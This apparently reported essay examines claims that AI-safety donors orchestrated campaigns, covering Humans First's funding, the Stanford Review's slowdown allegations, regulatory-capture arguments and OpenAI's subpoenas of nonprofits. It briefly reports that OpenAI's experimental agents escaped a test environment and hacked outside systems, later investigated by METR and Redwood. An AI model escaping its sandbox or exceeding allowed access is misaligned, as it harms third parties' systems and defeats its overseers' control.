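Schachtel was right about where the group came from. Jeremy Ornstein, one of its organisers, told NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* that the Center for AI Safety had incubated it and given it a loan. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* confirmed who had incorporated it. It also reported that people from the Center had asked Brendan Steinhauser, of the Alliance for Secure AI, who could lead the conservative half. He suggested Amy Kremer, a founder of Women for Trump who had helped organise the rally in Washington on 6 January 2021. Schachtel also wrote that the group's website did not mention the founders.

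He had no such evidence for the censorship charge. He cited no proposal by Humans First to control what AI systems may say, and NBC described the group's main campaign as an effort to make politicians refuse money from AI companies. In May more than 60 Trump loyalists signed the group's letter asking the president to have the most powerful new models examined and approved before release. That is strong regulation, similar to what the Center for AI Policy had wanted, but it concerns which systems companies may release, not what those systems may say.

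The claim that donors created these people's views is also weak. Joe Allen, a co-founder who had worked for Steve Bannon's *War Room* show, told Transformer that he was summing up his views as "Humans First" by May 2025, before he began planning the group with the Center that summer. He doesn't share the Center's fear that AI will end in ruin. Schachtel himself wrote that the organisers had not built the opinions of Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck, who had signed a related declaration, but had "harvested them." On that account, the organisers chose allies for views they already held, though such allies can still be useful to donors.

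Ornstein directly answered part of the charge by confirming the loan. Allen denied being anyone's puppet and said that Schachtel's article itself raised questions about "shadowy influence operations", which criticized the accuser without addressing the facts. The Center for AI Safety said it would prefer effective altruism to have less influence on AI safety, but did not address the $12 million.

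Kremer told the Washington Examiner that Dustin Moskovitz had not given to the Center for several years and that Humans First had taken none of his money. Transformer's figures show more than $10.5 million in gifts between November 2022 and early 2024, so the gifts may well have stopped. But the Center could still have lent Humans First money from a budget those gifts had helped fund. Kremer acknowledged to Transformer that Humans First had not repaid the loan, and she would not say how large it was. The group did not answer when Transformer asked whether it had other funders. Kremer called her accusers the real grifters, which does not address who funds Humans First.

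Her accusers have interests of their own. Schachtel is a policy adviser at Innovation Council Action, and Transformer places him among the "accelerationists", who want AI to develop with few restrictions. Transformer disclosed in the same article that its main funder is Coefficient Giving. Because Schachtel and Transformer agree about who founded the group, their interests matter less.

In April, Humans First became a purely conservative organisation with Kremer as its chair, and its progressives began to form a separate one. Kremer said the two sides operated too differently to share a group. In Transformer's view, the accusations also played a large part. Schachtel wrote in The Dossier that the change proved him right, because a genuine movement could not change its identity so quickly without an internal revolt. But Allen did leave because of the split. Schachtel had already treated the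 group's bipartisanship as a disguise, so it is hard to think of anything Humans First could have done that he would have counted as evidence against his theory.

Later versions of the accusation relied on weaker connections. In *Fake MAGA?*, Berrien inferred the group's politics from its use of Action Network, an online organising platform that markets itself to progressives. Berrien also portrayed the group as retreating from its "America First" branding by calling itself nonpartisan, but the nonpartisan description came first.

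The protests are a better test of whether the group was "astroturf". In the summer of 2026, Transformer's reporter went to one in New Jersey, where more than 30 people stood in wildfire smoke and rain to oppose a data centre. Local residents had already been fighting the project, and none of those who spoke to Transformer knew much about Humans First beyond its name. The protesters had a genuine complaint of their own, but it was about a data centre, so their presence does not show that the wider public supports the Center for AI Safety's agenda.

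### The "slowdown narrative"

The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, published the most ambitious investigation on 29 October 2026. It alleged that effective altruists had planned a campaign to win public support for a government-ordered slowdown. Its account begins on 21 July, when OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, disclosed that OpenAI's experimental agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into outside systems. The rest of the sequence is as follows:

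- 23 July: Representative Ted Lieu announced the "kill switch" bill.
- 28 July: Employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, with organisational help from Encode and another nonprofit, Guidelight AI Standards.
- 26 August: METR and Redwood Research, which both study AI risk, published a 91-page investigation of the incident.
- 8 September: Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".
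- 12 September: Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division agreed within hours.

The Review got some of the ties right, including that SFF and FLI fund Encode, which names them on its website, but it got others wrong. It reported that Jaan Tallinn founded and leads both funders. He is SFF's main donor and sits on FLI's board, but *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* (Field, 2025) names Max Tegmark as FLI's president and Anthony Aguirre as its executive director. The Review also called Anthropic the primary funder of Public First Action, but by that group's own totals, Anthropic provided at most 40% of its funding.

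The Review's most important error is its claim that the letter's signatories called on the government to slow down AI. The software developer Simon Willison quotes their actual request, which was for the United States to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed" to pace AI deliberately. Signatories could support developing those tools without wanting to slow AI now.

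Many of the other ties are personal. The Review lists who had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum, who had dated whom, and who had been housemates. In a small field, an investigator will find a link between almost any two people. If each member of a 1,000-person community knows 50 others chosen at random, two members have an average of 2.5 acquaintances in common and a more than 90% chance of having at least one. Real friendships are not random, but a shared friend is still poor evidence of a plot if nearly every pair has one. The Review would fail the same test, because its founder, Peter Thiel, was MIRI's lead donor in its early years.

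Coxon's resignation is the Review's strongest evidence of planning. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his statement from an account less than a week old. Three people, including Encode's Nathan Calvin and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, reposted the statement within 15 minutes, so some of them probably knew it was coming. Coxon says in Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* that he decided to leave by himself and then asked friends and AI safety people for advice. He could have made the decision alone and still planned the announcement, since people who want attention for a resignation often arrange an interview first. Planning the announcement would also have been a much smaller effort than planning the incident, the letter and the bill that came before it.

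Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long worked towards AGI himself, had made a similar charge six weeks before the Review in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He wrote that Coxon had received a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures in 2022 and had joined AI companies to change them from within. He attributed the figure to the Capital Research Center, a conservative group, and conceded that it was "online gossip at this point" because the records no longer seemed to be public. Coxon's fear seemed heartfelt to him.

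Even if the scholarship is real, it came too late to explain Coxon's worry about AI. The Hindustan Times profile traces that worry to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which he read at school. His later conduct also fits badly with the infiltration theory. A friend recalled trying to persuade him to stop working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, because it might be dangerous, but Coxon carried on. A former colleague at OpenAI remembered him as a "normal researcher" who was not especially vocal about safety.

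The incident did not depend on donors. OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed it, and the Review calls it a standalone cybersecurity incident. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI about it in August, and thezvi reported that California's attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission were also investigating. Safety groups reacted quickly, as they had said for years they would. PauseAI lists readiness for a shocking event among its conditions for success, and the Center for AI Policy had prepared for such an event. The Review treated the organised response as evidence that somebody had also organised its cause.

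Its findings do raise a better question about who supplies the facts. SFF and FLI fund both Encode, which helped to organise the letter, and Redwood, which helped to investigate the incident. When a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI that autumn, three of the five witnesses came from organisations in this community, among them METR's president. They were a sensible choice because few others have studied the subject for as long, but senators had reason to also hear from someone outside the community. None of the groups named seems to have published a detailed reply to the Review, so its errors have gone unanswered along with its sound points.

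### Do warnings serve the companies?

Several critics claim that AI companies welcome talk of extinction because it leads to rules that only they can afford to follow. This would be regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher, told Politico in 2023 that licensing would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Schachtel's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant*, published in The Dossier, makes the same argument from the right, calling Amodei's plan to slow the industry down an attempt to build a cartel.

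In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026), Nicolas Kayser-Bril of the German watchdog AlgorithmWatch thinks AI companies hold off regulation by flooding the debate with warnings about future risks, much as tobacco companies once did by sowing doubt about scientific findings. He thinks the warnings prevent regulation, whereas Raji and Schachtel expect them to bring it about. Both could happen in different places, but the same law cannot be evidence for both.

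Whether rules hurt small rivals depends on how lawmakers write them. Suppose that audits and paperwork cost any licensed company $20 million a year. That is 0.4% of spending for a company that spends $5 billion a year, but 20% for one that spends $100 million, which is the kind of disparity that worries Raji. Levine responded to Politico that the rules would apply only to the most powerful systems, so smaller developers would be exempt. If the threshold were $1 billion in annual spending, a growing company would pay nothing until it reached that size, when the cost would be 2% of its spending. An exemption therefore removes most of the financial barrier, but officials could still refuse a licence or take years to grant one.

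A cap on the power of AI systems, by contrast, would let companies behind the leaders keep building until they reached it, so the leaders would lose much of their advantage. People who think that warnings are a business strategy would need to explain why a market leader would want such a cap.

The companies' own record on regulation is mixed. Sam Altman urged Congress to license advanced AI in 2023, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed licensing that June because it "looks like picking winners". When California was debating SB 53 in 2025, OpenAI wrote to the governor. According to Calvin's account in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, the letter asked for an exemption that would have covered any company doing evaluation work with the federal government. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had not opposed the bill and had only offered comments to harmonise it with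 other standards. A company may like the idea of regulation more than any particular law. That would support the critics' suspicion of OpenAI, but the advocates were fighting OpenAI over the bill, which counts against the critics' suspicion of them.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) asked about the charge that safety advocacy promotes rules that favour Anthropic, and noted that Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in the company. Coefficient Giving declined to comment and Tallinn did not respond. Anthropic has said that all AI companies, including itself, need more scrutiny. Outsiders can at least check whether Anthropic acts on that statement, and its later support for letting the government block releases is consistent with it.

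Zvi Mowshowitz gives the best-known reply to the capture claim on his blog. He argues that companies that wanted to spread fear would encourage their staff to talk about it. He says they instead discourage it, mostly through cultural pressure, and that the most worried employees keep resigning to speak. For example, Robert O'Callahan left Google that autumn because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper. Kim's *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* notes that Coxon left Anthropic before his stock options vested, about ten weeks before the company went public. People who give up money to give a warning are unlikely to be doing it for their employer's profit.

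But the July letter shows that staff don't always have to resign first. On the day the letter was published, The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that its signatories included serving employees, among them chief executives and chief scientists. By the next day it had 1,224 signatures and the endorsement of both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Staff could evidently warn about AI in terms that their employers accepted. Mowshowitz's argument is stronger for harsher statements, such as Coxon's charge that his former employers were gambling with people's lives, though Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed.

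Connor Williams (2026), who shares the groups' fears, argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to AI companies to oppose them. Schachtel thinks donors' links to Anthropic make the movement's demands too strong, but if Williams is right, they make those demands too weak. The links alone don't show which of them is right.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

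Most investigators can only ask groups who funds them, but in 2025 OpenAI used the courts to demand an answer. Musk had sued to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company, and OpenAI suspected that he or another competitor was behind the nonprofits that also objected. According to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025), OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits critical of it, including Encode, FLI, the San Francisco Foundation and The Midas Project, a one-person watchdog in Oklahoma.

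OpenAI was also tracing ties, and some were real. Musk gave FLI $10 million in 2015, FLI funds Encode, and Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case. Kwon also said that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. Encode's public list of funders supports his claim, since it gives no amounts or dates. One of the nine requests to Encode asked for the amounts and dates.

OpenAI's other requests went far beyond Musk. It asked Encode for all documents and communications about SB 53, a bill the group was trying to get passed. It asked Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, for everything he had about OpenAI's governance and restructuring. Johnston said this meant listing every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had spoken to. He also said his organisation had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year, which he suggested made it unlikely that Musk was funding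 it. Kwon said that asking for "all" documents was standard language that lawyers on each side would then narrow. That may be normal between large companies, but the small groups still had to find lawyers to negotiate narrower requests.

Encode denied any link with Musk. Calvin said that Musk did not fund the group and that its staff had never spoken to him. Encode's later conduct supports the denial. In May 2026 Calvin disparaged Musk's AI company in TIME's *Musk’s Failed OpenAI Lawsuit Underscores xAI’s Struggles*, and Encode AI publicised a letter in which safety nonprofits warned SpaceX investors about xAI's safety record. Calvin also accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics. The request about SB 53 lends that accusation some support, because the Musk case does not easily explain it. Calvin's reply did not give the amounts and dates of Encode's other gifts.

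OpenAI got little information from its requests. Encode refused to hand over its private communications, and Calvin said OpenAI never answered the objection. In August 2025 a magistrate judge blocked further inquiries into Musk's bid to buy OpenAI and Meta's possible role in it (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). In October Kwon said that this stage of the case had closed with most of OpenAI's questions unanswered. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims (OPB, 2026, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*). OpenAI does not appear to have published any evidence that Musk paid these groups to oppose it.

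The subpoenas caused problems for the groups. Johnston tried to buy legal insurance, but every insurer refused him, at least one of them citing the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Calvin called the period the most stressful of his professional life. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's mission alignment team, wrote that the subpoenas did not "seem great" and that saying so might put his career at risk. The demands may also have worried donors who prefer privacy, but nobody seems to have asked those donors.

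The recipients remained publicly active. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, another of the seven, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident in 2026. Encode helped organise *Pacing the Frontier*, which OpenAI endorsed.
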